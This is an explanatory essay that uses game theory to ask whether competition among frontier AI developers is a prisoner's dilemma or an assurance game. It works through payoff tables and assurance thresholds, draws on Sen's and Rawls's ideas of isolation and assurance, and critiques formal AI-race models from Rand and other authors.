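# Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and what does fairness then ask of each developer?

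## What separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game?

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In both, the players would all do better if everyone cooperated than if nobody did, but they may still fail to cooperate, for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each player wants to cooperate as long as the others will, and refuses only for fear that they won't.

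Writers on artificial intelligence use both models to describe competition among frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon backed the idea. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. In the paper's model, the companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, because it would end the profits of the leader and the laggard alike.

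Suppose a company offers to slow down if its rivals do. Whether it would have any reason to keep its word depends on which game it is in, and the literature is split on that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, which it says centers on a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

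### Four payoffs, four games

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, either to restrain (hold capability growth to a pace that safety work can match) or to race (advance as fast as possible). A developer's payoff is R (the reward) when both restrain, T (the temptation) when it alone races, P (the punishment) when both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) when it alone restrains. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

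| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

A payoff is a score for everything the player cares about, which may include much more than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that people rationally pursuing any goals, selfish or not, can land in the dilemma. So a developer's four payoffs already include its fear of a catastrophe, weighted by how likely it thinks the catastrophe is, and nobody can add that fear again as a separate reason to hold back.

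A player's *best reply* is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given the other player's choice. A *dominant strategy* is the best reply to every choice the other player might make. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone.

A player's best reply depends on whether R exceeds T if the rival restrains, and on whether P exceeds S if the rival races. Whether both players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing depends on a separate comparison, between R and P.

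| Game | Payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race | both race |
| Assurance game | R > T and P > S, with R the best payoff of all | restrain | race | both restrain; both race |
| Harmony game | R > T and S > P | restrain | restrain | both restrain |
| Deadlock | T > R and P > S, with P > R | race | race | both race |

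(One combination is missing, T > R with S > P. That is the game of chicken, in which each driver wants to be the one who doesn't swerve but would rather swerve than crash.)

Harmony and deadlock get little attention because their outcomes follow directly from the payoffs. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thought this a mistake. He was writing about states, and advised that when they conflict, we should suspect deadlock before asking why they missed a common interest, since they may not have had one. (His test for harmony is slightly different: whether a player would rather be the lone cooperator than the lone defector, S > T.) The same warning applies to AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6 in each round. These payoffs make each round a deadlock, since two reckless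 players do better than two careful ones if we leave aside the risk of losing everything at the end. The race as a whole can become a dilemma only when the players count that risk.

### Where the two names come from

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of a game with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In it, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

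The stag hunt is two centuries older than the prisoner's dilemma. In *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, written in 1754, Rousseau imagines a party hunting a deer, where each man knows he must stay at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it without scruple and cares little that his companions lose their deer.

Modern versions of Rousseau's stag hunt are much more precise. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, notes that Rousseau left out the value of a hare, the value of a share of the deer and the hunt's chance of success, and supplies his own numbers: 4 for hunting deer together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for hunting deer alone. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, acknowledge that Rousseau credited his hunters with far less reasoning than game theorists do, since his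 hunters didn't think even about the next day. The name "assurance game" comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose version, like the philosopher John Rawls's, concerned what people owe one another as well as what they will do.

### One number apart

Take R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so A should restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so A should race. B faces the same payoffs. Each does best by matching the other, so this is an assurance game with two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. The mixed cells are unstable because either player would gain by switching. In the top right cell, A would get 2 instead of 0 by switching to racing, and B would get 4 instead of 3 by switching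 to restraint.

Now raise T from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, nothing has changed and A should race too. But if B restrains, A now gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. Racing is now dominant, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both developers to race and get 2 each.

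The games differ in the payoff to racing *alone*, while the other side holds back. Mutual restraint is worth twice as much as mutual racing in both tables, so an onlooker could not tell from two developers' sincere agreement that a race is bad for everyone which game they were in.

Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the social contract*, makes the same point with three versions of a story about two men in a rowboat. The men are equally decent in each version, but their incentives differ. In the first, they sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each wants to row whatever the other does, so this is a harmony game. In the second, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other will. This is a stag hunt. The third version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each man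 has his own pair of oars again, but there is no dinner, so each does better by resting whatever the other does, though both would rather row together than both rest.

The two games also differ in what a player has to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the prisoner's dilemma, A can work out its move from its own payoffs without knowing anything about B. In the assurance game, A needs a view about what B will do, while B is trying to form a view about A.

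### The assurance threshold

How confident does A have to be? Let q be the probability, in A's judgment, that B restrains. Then A can expect

- from restraint: qR + (1 − q)S
- from racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Subtracting one from the other, restraint is better when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what A gains by matching a rival that restrains, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right side is what A loses by restraining alone against a rival that races, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for q gives the assurance threshold, the probability of the rival's restraint at which the two choices break even:

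q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the first table, R − T is 1 and P − S is 2, so q* = 2/3. If A thinks B is 80 percent likely to show restraint, A's expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. At 50 percent, the expected payoffs are 2 and 2.5, so A should race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. For Skyrms's deer hunters, the threshold is 3/4.

The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. R − T is negative, so the left side of the inequality is never above zero, while the right side is never below zero. The second table's numbers give q* = 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would gain 1 by racing.

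The difference between the games is partly a matter of degree. If T is 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold q* rises to 0.8, and as T approaches 4, q* approaches 1. With a threshold of 99 percent, the game is still an assurance game, but developers who can't see into one another's laboratories would probably behave as if it were a prisoner's dilemma. Oye's remark that in a game played once only the order of the payoffs matters in theory, not their size, therefore needs qualifying. The order is enough to find the equilibria, but a player who is unsure what the other will do also needs the sizes to decide how to act.

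Mutual restraint is harder to achieve with more developers. Suppose A has four rivals, and restraint pays off only if all of them restrain. If A thinks each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is about 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds A needs.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An assurance game has two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose between them. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to rank them.

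One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it is better for every player. In the first table mutual restraint does so easily, 4 to 2.

*Risk dominance* compares equilibria by how much the players stand to lose if they are wrong about each other. Each equilibrium is scored by multiplying the losses each player would take by departing from it alone, and the one with the larger product risk-dominates. A developer that departs from mutual restraint falls from 4 to 3, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. One that departs from mutual racing falls from 2 to 0, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Mutual racing therefore risk-dominates mutual restraint. When both players have the same payoffs, a quicker test is to assume the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. Racing then has the higher expected payoff if T + P exceeds R + S, and here 5 exceeds 4. Equivalently, racing risk-dominates whenever q*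 is above one half.

The two rankings can agree. If the payoff for restraining alone were 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to 1/3 and mutual restraint would rank first in both.

When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, theorists have disagreed about which should take priority. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, though van Damme and Carlsson report that the pair knew how questionable their justification was, and Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the conflict with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The best outcome is for both of you to accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 percent sure that the stranger will too. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over.

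Risk dominance also prevails in models of whole populations. Skyrms reports that when players mostly drift toward whichever strategy is doing well and occasionally switch at random, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because a handful of companies whose executives know one another is not much like such a population. It does suggest that people can agree on the best outcome and still settle into a worse one for a very long time.

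### Changing the payoffs or earning the confidence

In the prisoner's dilemma of the second table, A races whatever it learns about B, so someone has to change the payoffs to get A to hold back. A penalty of 2 on any developer that races alone would bring T back down to 3 and restore the first table, where each developer still has to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. A penalty of more than 2 on racing, whether alone or together, would make restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does, so neither would need to trust the other.

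Mutual restraint in the assurance game doesn't require changing the payoffs, but A lacks a good reason to put the probability of B's restraint above two-thirds. The reason has to be good because a developer that restrains on a mistaken belief gets the worst payoff in the table. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* describes states in the same position: policies that reward everyone if the others cooperate may bring disaster if they don't. B's promise alone is weak evidence. Even if B intends to race, it gets 3 instead of 2 when A restrains, so it has reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. A therefore needs evidence that a developer intent on racing would find hard to produce.

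## What did Sen and Rawls mean by isolation and assurance?

Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, introduced the two games to address a question about saving. The social rate of discount is the rate at which a society will give up consumption now for more consumption later. Sen doubted that it could be estimated from how much people choose to save, because what people save when each decides alone may be a poor guide to what they would like everyone to save.

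### Saving for the next generation

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose A and B each have one unit of income to consume or save, and each unit saved becomes four units for the next generation. Each cares about other people, living or unborn, a fifth as much as about themselves. If A saves alone, A loses 1 and values the next generation's gain at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so A won't do it. If both save, A loses 1, counts B's loss as a further 0.2, and values the next generation's eight units at 1.6. That leaves A 0.4 better off than if neither had saved. The table gives every payoff relative to nobody saving, with A's first.

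| | B saves | B consumes |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| **A consumes** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which A gains 0.2 by consuming whatever B does.

Suppose there are a thousand such people. Someone deciding alone still needs a return of five units on each unit saved before saving is worthwhile. But if the same person could vote on a rule that made all thousand save, a return of just over one unit would be enough, because the voter would mostly be weighing losses to other people today against gains to people in the future, and their own sacrifice would be a tiny part of the total. An economist who used the five-unit figure to measure how much these people care about the future would greatly underestimate it.

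Sen's isolation paradox is the prisoner's dilemma extended to any number of people, as Karbowski (2016) explains in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*. The assurance problem differs only in that each person prefers to cooperate when all the others do.

The savings example becomes an assurance problem if A and B would each feel bad about consuming while the other saved, and this lowers the payoff for consuming alone by 0.3. That payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 from saving together, so each now wants to save if the other will. By the formula for the assurance threshold, A should save if B is more than two-thirds likely to save.

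In the isolation paradox, everyone would vote to make saving compulsory for all, including themselves, but nobody would keep a voluntary pact to save. The pact therefore needs enforcement, and a fine of more than 0.2 for consuming would be enough. In the assurance problem, the same pact can hold without a fine as long as each person is confident that the others will keep it.

The assurance problem is harder to solve with many people than this suggests. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, points out that under Sen's definition cooperation is the best reply only if *all* the others cooperate. In a population of a thousand, even if each person is independently 99.9 percent likely to save, the chance that all the others save is only about 37 percent. Hammond's version for very large populations needs the payoff from cooperating to jump suddenly when cooperation becomes universal,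 and it is hard to think of many real schemes in which one shirker in a million would remove everybody else's reason to cooperate. Rawls would drop the requirement that all the others cooperate.

### Acting as if one had other preferences

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen (1974) returned to the two games to ask what morality adds to preference. Take two people whose real preferences are those of the prisoner's dilemma. If both act on them, each gets 0 in the savings table. If both act *as if* they had assurance-game preferences, and trust each other to do so, each gets 0.4, which is better even by the selfish preferences they set aside. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, notes that Sen stressed this benefit of following a moral rule of behavior.

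They could also act as if they wanted to save whatever the other did. Two such people would also both save, without needing to trust each other. But if one of them were paired with someone determined to consume, the saver would get −0.2, while a person acting on assurance-game preferences who knew the other would consume would also consume and get 0.

Sen's larger proposal was to treat a morality as a ranking of preference orderings, each of which ranks outcomes such as saving together or consuming alone. A morality might put the unconditional cooperator's preferences highest, the assurance-game player's next and the prisoner's dilemma player's last. This ranking can describe a person who wants to consume but thinks it would be better to be someone who wanted to save, which a single preference ordering cannot represent. Moralities can also differ by degrees, since two people may agree that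 the prisoner's dilemma preferences are the worst but disagree about which of the others is best.

One objection is that acting as if they had better preferences benefits the pair when both do it, but each person still does better by not doing it. Even if B is sure to act on the as-if preferences, A's real preferences favor consuming, by 0.6 to 0.4. The ranking therefore gives A a moral reason to save without weakening A's reason to consume. Sen came to accept something like this. In a later essay, *Rational Fools*, he argued that people sometimes act from commitment, and Peacock finds Sen's descriptions of commitment strikingly similar to his descriptions of acting on an as-if ranking. In both, a person does something other than pursue her own goals as well as she can. Whether that is irrational depends on what rationality requires, which the games don't determine.

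Hammond thinks a utilitarian should want every isolation paradox turned into an assurance problem, and discusses several other ways to do this. One is to add a "warm glow", the satisfaction some people get from contributing. Another is what psychologists call quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice influenced what others do, though they don't really believe it. In the savings table, A would save if A acted as though saving made B at least 34 percentage points more likely to save. Hammond's conclusion is fairly discouraging for large groups. If only some people think this way, even they will cooperate only if they make up nearly the whole population.

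### Why the willing might still want penalties

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) took the distinction from Sen's article and applied it to public goods. These are goods that many people want and that all must enjoy in the same amount, if at all. National defense is the usual example, because a citizen gets the same protection from invasion whether or not she pays her taxes.

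Rawls used the terms a little differently from Sen. For Sen, isolation and assurance are different games, and which one a group is in depends on what its members want. For Rawls, they are closer to two problems that the same group may have to solve in turn. The isolation problem is to notice that decisions that are sensible for each person separately are producing a worse outcome for everyone, and to work out what binding agreement would be best for all. The assurance problem comes next. Each person's willingness to contribute depends on the others' contributions, so those who have agreed need to know that the others are keeping the agreement.

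Rawls thought penalties had a role even among people willing to cooperate, and that it was superficial to suppose that government exists only because people are selfish or unjust. In his example of a voluntary income tax, citizens share a sense of justice, know that they share it, and all want to support the scheme, but they may still lack full confidence in one another. Some will suspect that others aren't paying, and will be tempted to stop paying themselves. Without an official interpretation of the rules, people can easily find excuses not to pay, and they know their neighbors can too. Because people are generally aware of all this, the scheme may collapse even though nobody set out to cheat.

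A penalty for nonpayment therefore helps a willing taxpayer mainly by giving her a reason to think that her neighbor has paid, rather than by frightening her. Rawls describes effective penalties as "men's security to one another" and calls the argument Hobbes's thesis, after the philosopher who held that only a sovereign with the power to punish could bring people out of a state of war. Rawls adds that in a just society the sanctions would be mild and might never be used.

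The assurance version of the savings example supports his point about mildness. Without a fine, A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will save. A fine of 0.1 on anyone who consumes is too small to make saving the better choice regardless of what B does, but it lowers that threshold to one-third. B faces the same fine, so A also has more reason to expect B to save.

Rawls limited the argument to "normal circumstances" and to large communities, where people can't expect to know one another's integrity well enough to do without enforcement. He did not say that a small group whose members could watch each other would need it. Enforcement also has disadvantages, because it requires taxes and officials may punish the wrong people. Rawls held that setting up a coercive agency is rational only if these disadvantages are smaller than the loss of liberty from leaving the scheme unstable.

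Later in the book, while arguing for a natural duty to support just institutions and help establish them, Rawls separates two threats to an existing fair scheme. People may be tempted to shirk because they benefit from the public good anyway, and people who would gladly do their share may hold back because they suspect others of shirking. This suspicion is strongest where it is dangerous to keep the rules while others break them. Rawls's example is disarmament, where mutual fear can keep even just people permanently hostile. He wants public institutions to remove the temptation, which would also remove the grounds for suspicion, at least in a well-ordered society, where people accept the same principles of justice and know that the others do too. His assurance problem is therefore broader than Sen's assurance game, in which nobody is tempted to shirk if they know the others will do their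 part.

### A sense of justice that everyone knows about

Penalties can remove temptation, and Rawls thought a sense of justice could too. In a footnote on the prisoner's dilemma, he remarks that the two prisoners' problem would be solved if they shared the knowledge that both were utilitarians, or that both accepted his principles of justice. Each prisoner needs the right motive and needs to know that the other has it.

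Rawls develops the idea in section 76, where he concedes that acting fairly is not generally a person's best reply to the fairness of others, because a free rider can do better still. A strong enough sense of justice removes this temptation, because people who want to be fair to those who have been fair to them no longer wish to profit at their expense. If everyone recognizes that this desire is common and effective, nobody has to break the rules in self-defense out of suspicion that others will.

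The feeling that lowered the payoff by 0.3 in the savings example was a small sense of justice of this kind. The reduction had to exceed 0.2, the gain from free-riding, or the game would have remained a prisoner's dilemma. The feeling also had to be conditional. If A had felt equally bad about consuming when B consumed too, A would have saved whatever B did, and the result would have been a harmony game, with no need for assurance. Rawls's sense of justice is conditional in this way, since it leads us to do our share "when we believe that others, or sufficiently many of them, will do theirs." The words "sufficiently many" mean that cooperation can survive some defection in his assurance problem, whereas one defector was enough to end it in Sen's.

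Rawls expected the arrangement to grow stronger with time. People become attached to those they see doing their part, and this attachment strengthens their desire to do theirs, which others see in turn. When someone breaks the rules, guilt tends to lead him to follow them again.

In section 86 Rawls asks whether a clear-headed person would want to keep such a sense of justice. He considers someone in a well-ordered society who knows that the others are just and wonders whether to only pretend to be just himself. Keeping up the pretense would make this person less spontaneous. He couldn't choose whom he harmed, since cheating on his taxes would hurt his friends along with everyone else. He would cut himself off from a shared life that Rawls counts as a great good, and he would fail to express his nature as a free and equal rational being. Nor could he keep the sense of justice for ordinary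 days and drop it when there was enough to gain, because a person who is ready to do that no longer has one. Rawls concludes that being just is each person's best reply to the others' being just. He doesn't claim that this would persuade an egoist, and he accepts that justice may not be a good at all for some people, though he thinks penalties against them are still justified.

If the argument works, mutual justice is an equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee that people will act justly, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the assurance game. The man in section 86 already knows that the others are just, because Rawls included that knowledge in his description of a well-ordered society. How real citizens could learn this is a separate question, and it became harder to answer when Rawls changed his mind about what they could be expected to share.

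### Can public reasoning supply the assurance?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls accepted in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that modern societies will effectively always contain a variety of reasonable religious and philosophical worldviews. Citizens could no longer count on one another to value justice for the reasons in section 86, some of which belong to a particular philosophy of the person. He now hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews support the same political principles for their own reasons. A Catholic and an atheist might both be fully committed to those principles and still be unable to see each other's reasons.

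The philosopher Paul Weithman argues that Rawls's answer was public reason, the practice of justifying political positions by values that all citizens can share. Rawls held that citizens have a moral duty of civility to be ready to explain their votes on fundamental questions in such terms. *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier 2015) describes Weithman as holding that the duty is also useful in practice, because citizens who habitually argue from the common principles give others evidence that they accept those principles.

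Hadfield and Macedo (2011), in *Rational Reasonableness*, reach a similar view from a different starting point. They compare Rawls's theory with a rational-choice model of legal order and find that a shared system of reasoning plays much the same role in both. Citizens need confidence that others will return their willingness to live under principles that fall short of their own ideals. In the published version (2012), they argue that a mutual commitment to basing law on shared reasons can provide that confidence as common knowledge: each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Private conviction can't do this because nobody else can observe it. I may be certain of my own good faith and quite sure of yours, and still hold back because I doubt that you are sure of mine. When people give their reasons openly, everyone can see the evidence and see that everyone else sees it too.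 This is the best argument for public reason as a source of assurance, and it would apply even to people who had no doubts about their own motives.

One reply to them, *Grounding Public Reasons in Rationality* (2012), gives the counterexample of a medical student who internalizes compassion only if it serves his rational aims. He may look just like a compassionate student to others. A citizen who had learned the language of shared reasons on the same condition would be equally hard to distinguish from a just citizen.

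Thrasher and Vallier object that public reasoning gives citizens little assurance about one another, because it is noisy and requires almost no sacrifice from the speaker. Rawls's final position, the "wide view", lets citizens argue from their religion or philosophy as long as they supply public reasons in due course. When someone defends restrictions on abortion in religious terms, listeners can't easily tell whether she accepts the common principles and is speaking her own language, or has rejected them. Misreadings can also spread, because people take their cue from other people's reactions, much as traders in a bubble take theirs from prices. Assurance can fail even if no one lies, because citizens who want to be just may begin to doubt that others will act on what they say.

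The numbers they use to illustrate the point don't quite support it. In their game, two people who comply with the principles of justice get 4 each, someone who complies alone gets 2, and someone who doesn't comply gets 3 whatever the other does. They say that mutual noncompliance risk-dominates, but the assurance threshold here is exactly one-half, which is a tie. Someone who intends not to comply also has no motive to give false assurances, because the other person's compliance gains them nothing. Their prose describes a slightly different game, in which a lone defector does better than each of two defectors. If the lone defector gets 3.5, the threshold rises to two-thirds and a defector gains by misleading the other person. The objection survives, but it depends on there being a gain from free-riding, which Rawls's sense of justice was supposed to reduce.

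Gerald Gaus, another critic, observes in *A Tale of Two Sets* (2011) that theories of public reason justify institutions to an idealized public whose members are free of some of the biases and distortions of actual people. But actual people have to assure each other, and a principle that every idealized citizen would endorse may leave them as unsure of each other as before.

*Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* makes perhaps the most damaging argument. Public reasons often fail to settle a question. When shared values can support several conclusions, a citizen can pick the one that suits her private interests and defend it in impeccable public terms, so her listeners learn very little from what she says, even though it is perfectly clear. Most of Rawls's followers nonetheless accept this failure to settle questions as harmless.

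A signal is stronger evidence of commitment when pretenders are much less likely to send it than committed citizens are. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a fellow citizen is truly committed to the common principles. If committed citizens speak in public terms 95 percent of the time and pretenders 90 percent, hearing her do so raises your estimate to 51 percent. If you instead see her make a sacrifice that 90 percent of committed citizens would make but only 30 percent of pretenders would, your estimate rises to 75 percent.

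Defenders of Rawls have moved in this direction. Wong and Li, in *Talk May Be Cheap, but Deeds Seldom Cheat*, argue that officials reassure each other through a long record of civic deeds as well as through public reason, and that such a record is costly for the unreasonable to build. This fits Weithman's view that assurance accumulates over years and doesn't depend on any one debate. It also concedes a good deal to the critics, since much of the assurance now comes from deeds. Kogelmann and Stich, in *When Public Reason Fails Us* (2016), also want a costly signal, but they favor "convergence discourse", in which citizens support the common principles with reasons they don't all share. They suggest that a more diverse society would be better at assuring its members. Fryfogle (2018), in *The Fragility of Convergence*, replies that deep diversity would undermine this assurance as well.

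Thrasher and Vallier would rather rely on what they call choreographers, public events or institutions that show everyone what to do. Drivers at a busy crossing with a traffic light don't have to guess each other's intentions, and citizens who disagree about almost everything can still follow the rulings of the same court. This is better than trying to judge sincerity from speeches. But a green light makes it safe to go only if the drivers on the other road stop at red, and Thrasher and Vallier say that citizens must believe others will follow the choreographer too. A court can settle what counts as doing one's share, which removes the easy excuses that worried Rawls in the case of the voluntary tax. He thought that in a large society the court's rulings would also need to be backed by penalties.

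## Which payoffs make the AI race one game or the other?

Nobody has measured the payoffs in the AI race, but models can show which beliefs about it lead to which game.

### One race at three levels of danger

The numbers in this illustration are invented. If no disaster occurs, each developer gets 50 when both restrain or both race. A developer that races alone gets 80, and one that restrains alone gets 20. A disaster leaves both with 0. Its probability is zero if both restrain, d1 if one races and d2 if both race. The four payoffs are therefore

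R = 50, T = 80(1 − d1), P = 50(1 − d2), S = 20(1 − d1).

| d1 | d2 | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 48 | 25 | 12 | Assurance game |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 50 | 48 | 10 | 12 | Harmony game |

The rewards for winning and losing are the same in every row, and only the danger changes. When d1 is 0.1, a lone racer can expect to keep most of its 80, so racing is the better choice even if its rival holds back. When d1 is 0.4, racing alone is worth slightly less than mutual restraint. If d2 is 0.5, the result is an assurance game. A developer gains only 2 by matching a restrained rival and loses 13 by restraining alone, so it does better to hold back only if it is more than about 87% sure that its rival will too (q* ≈ 0.87). If d2 is 0.8 instead, two racers are so likely to cause a disaster that a developer does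 better to hold back even if its rival races.

The race is an assurance game only if R exceeds T, which happens once d1 passes 0.375, and racing remains the best reply to racing, so that P exceeds S. Together these conditions require R + P to exceed T + S. With these numbers, that means d2 must be less than twice d1, so the second developer to start racing must add less danger than the first did. If each adds the same amount, rising danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game, with no assurance game in between.

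It's hard to say how much a second reckless project adds to the risk of disaster. It might add little, because one could be enough to cause a disaster. But two racers might also push each other to skip precautions that each would take alone.

The illustration favors racing because it scores a disaster only 20 points below losing safely, which is too small a gap for human extinction. If a disaster counts as −1,000 instead of 0, T falls below R once d1 passes 2.8 percent. People who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about which game developers are playing because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

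### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early formal model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, recounts that the model showed how competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress can make matters worse. But the model didn't allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning, which is the possibility that matters most to the assurance case.

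In the Rand report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) allow for both games despite the title. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and receive a payoff of *a*, while the other receives *b* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, each loses *c*, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers, regardless of which country develops AGI.

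Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x. The expected gain is

g = (½ − x)(a − b),

and the price is c. If g is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, it's an assurance game.

Suppose a is 100, b is 20 and x is ¼, so that g is 20. If c is 10, the payoffs are T = 70, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 30, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, they are R = 60, T = 55, P = 35 and S = 15, which make it an assurance game. The assurance threshold in this model is g/c, or 80 percent when c is 25 and 40 percent when c is 50.

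However large c becomes, racing remains the best reply to racing. A rival that accelerates has already imposed all of c on both countries, so joining it adds no danger and recovers an even chance of winning. This is an extreme case of the illustration's condition that the second racer must add less danger than the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. It would also change if followers did better than leaders, perhaps by learning from them, because g would then be negative and neither country would have a reason to accelerate.

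The Rand model therefore supports calling the race a prisoner's dilemma only for someone who already believes that g exceeds c, and Abraham and colleagues estimate neither g nor c. But they expect incentives to keep favoring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

Another Rand paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a bleaker game. The United States and China play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes, both of which make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes cumulative existential and systemic risks. Sabotage is a different choice from racing,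 but the result resembles the illustration, where the dilemma holds until the shared danger is large enough.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a formula for security rivalry and apply the same reasoning to AI companies. Each side's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is the rivalry coefficient. They argue that each side cuts alignment work to the minimum because that work slows capability growth, and they call the result a prisoner's dilemma whenever ψ is above zero.

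The formula doesn't quite produce that result. Suppose a developer's capability is 1 if it restrains and 2 if it races.

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| ψ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Deadlock |

Racing is dominant in both rows, and would be even without rivalry, because a developer's own capability always counts in its favor. But mutual restraint beats mutual racing only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that a rival's capability hurts a developer more than its own helps. If ψ is less than 1, both developers prefer mutual racing.

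The formula also has no term for catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues leave it out because they see strategic defeat as an immediate threat and misalignment as a prospective one. Some governments and executives may think this way, but the conclusion depends entirely on that assumption. If racing by either side lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5, the ψ = 2 row becomes R = −1, T = −1.5, P = −3.5 and S = −4.5, which is an assurance game with a threshold of two-thirds.

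A more serious objection to the assurance case is that even a catastrophe terrible for everyone may give no firm a reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats deployment as an investment that a firm can make now or delay. It shows that when a catastrophe would harm every firm equally, the harm cancels out of each firm's decision to deploy or wait. Firms can then rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because firms expect to lose by more deployments but have no more reason to hold back.

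In the Rand model, this cancellation applies only when a country's rival accelerates. The country then incurs c whether or not it accelerates too, so c has no effect on its choice. If the rival restrains itself, the country incurs c only by accelerating, so c doesn't cancel. The argument is therefore convincing for firms that are sure somebody will deploy soon. It doesn't show that a firm would deploy if it were sure the others wouldn't, and that is the case in which the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ.

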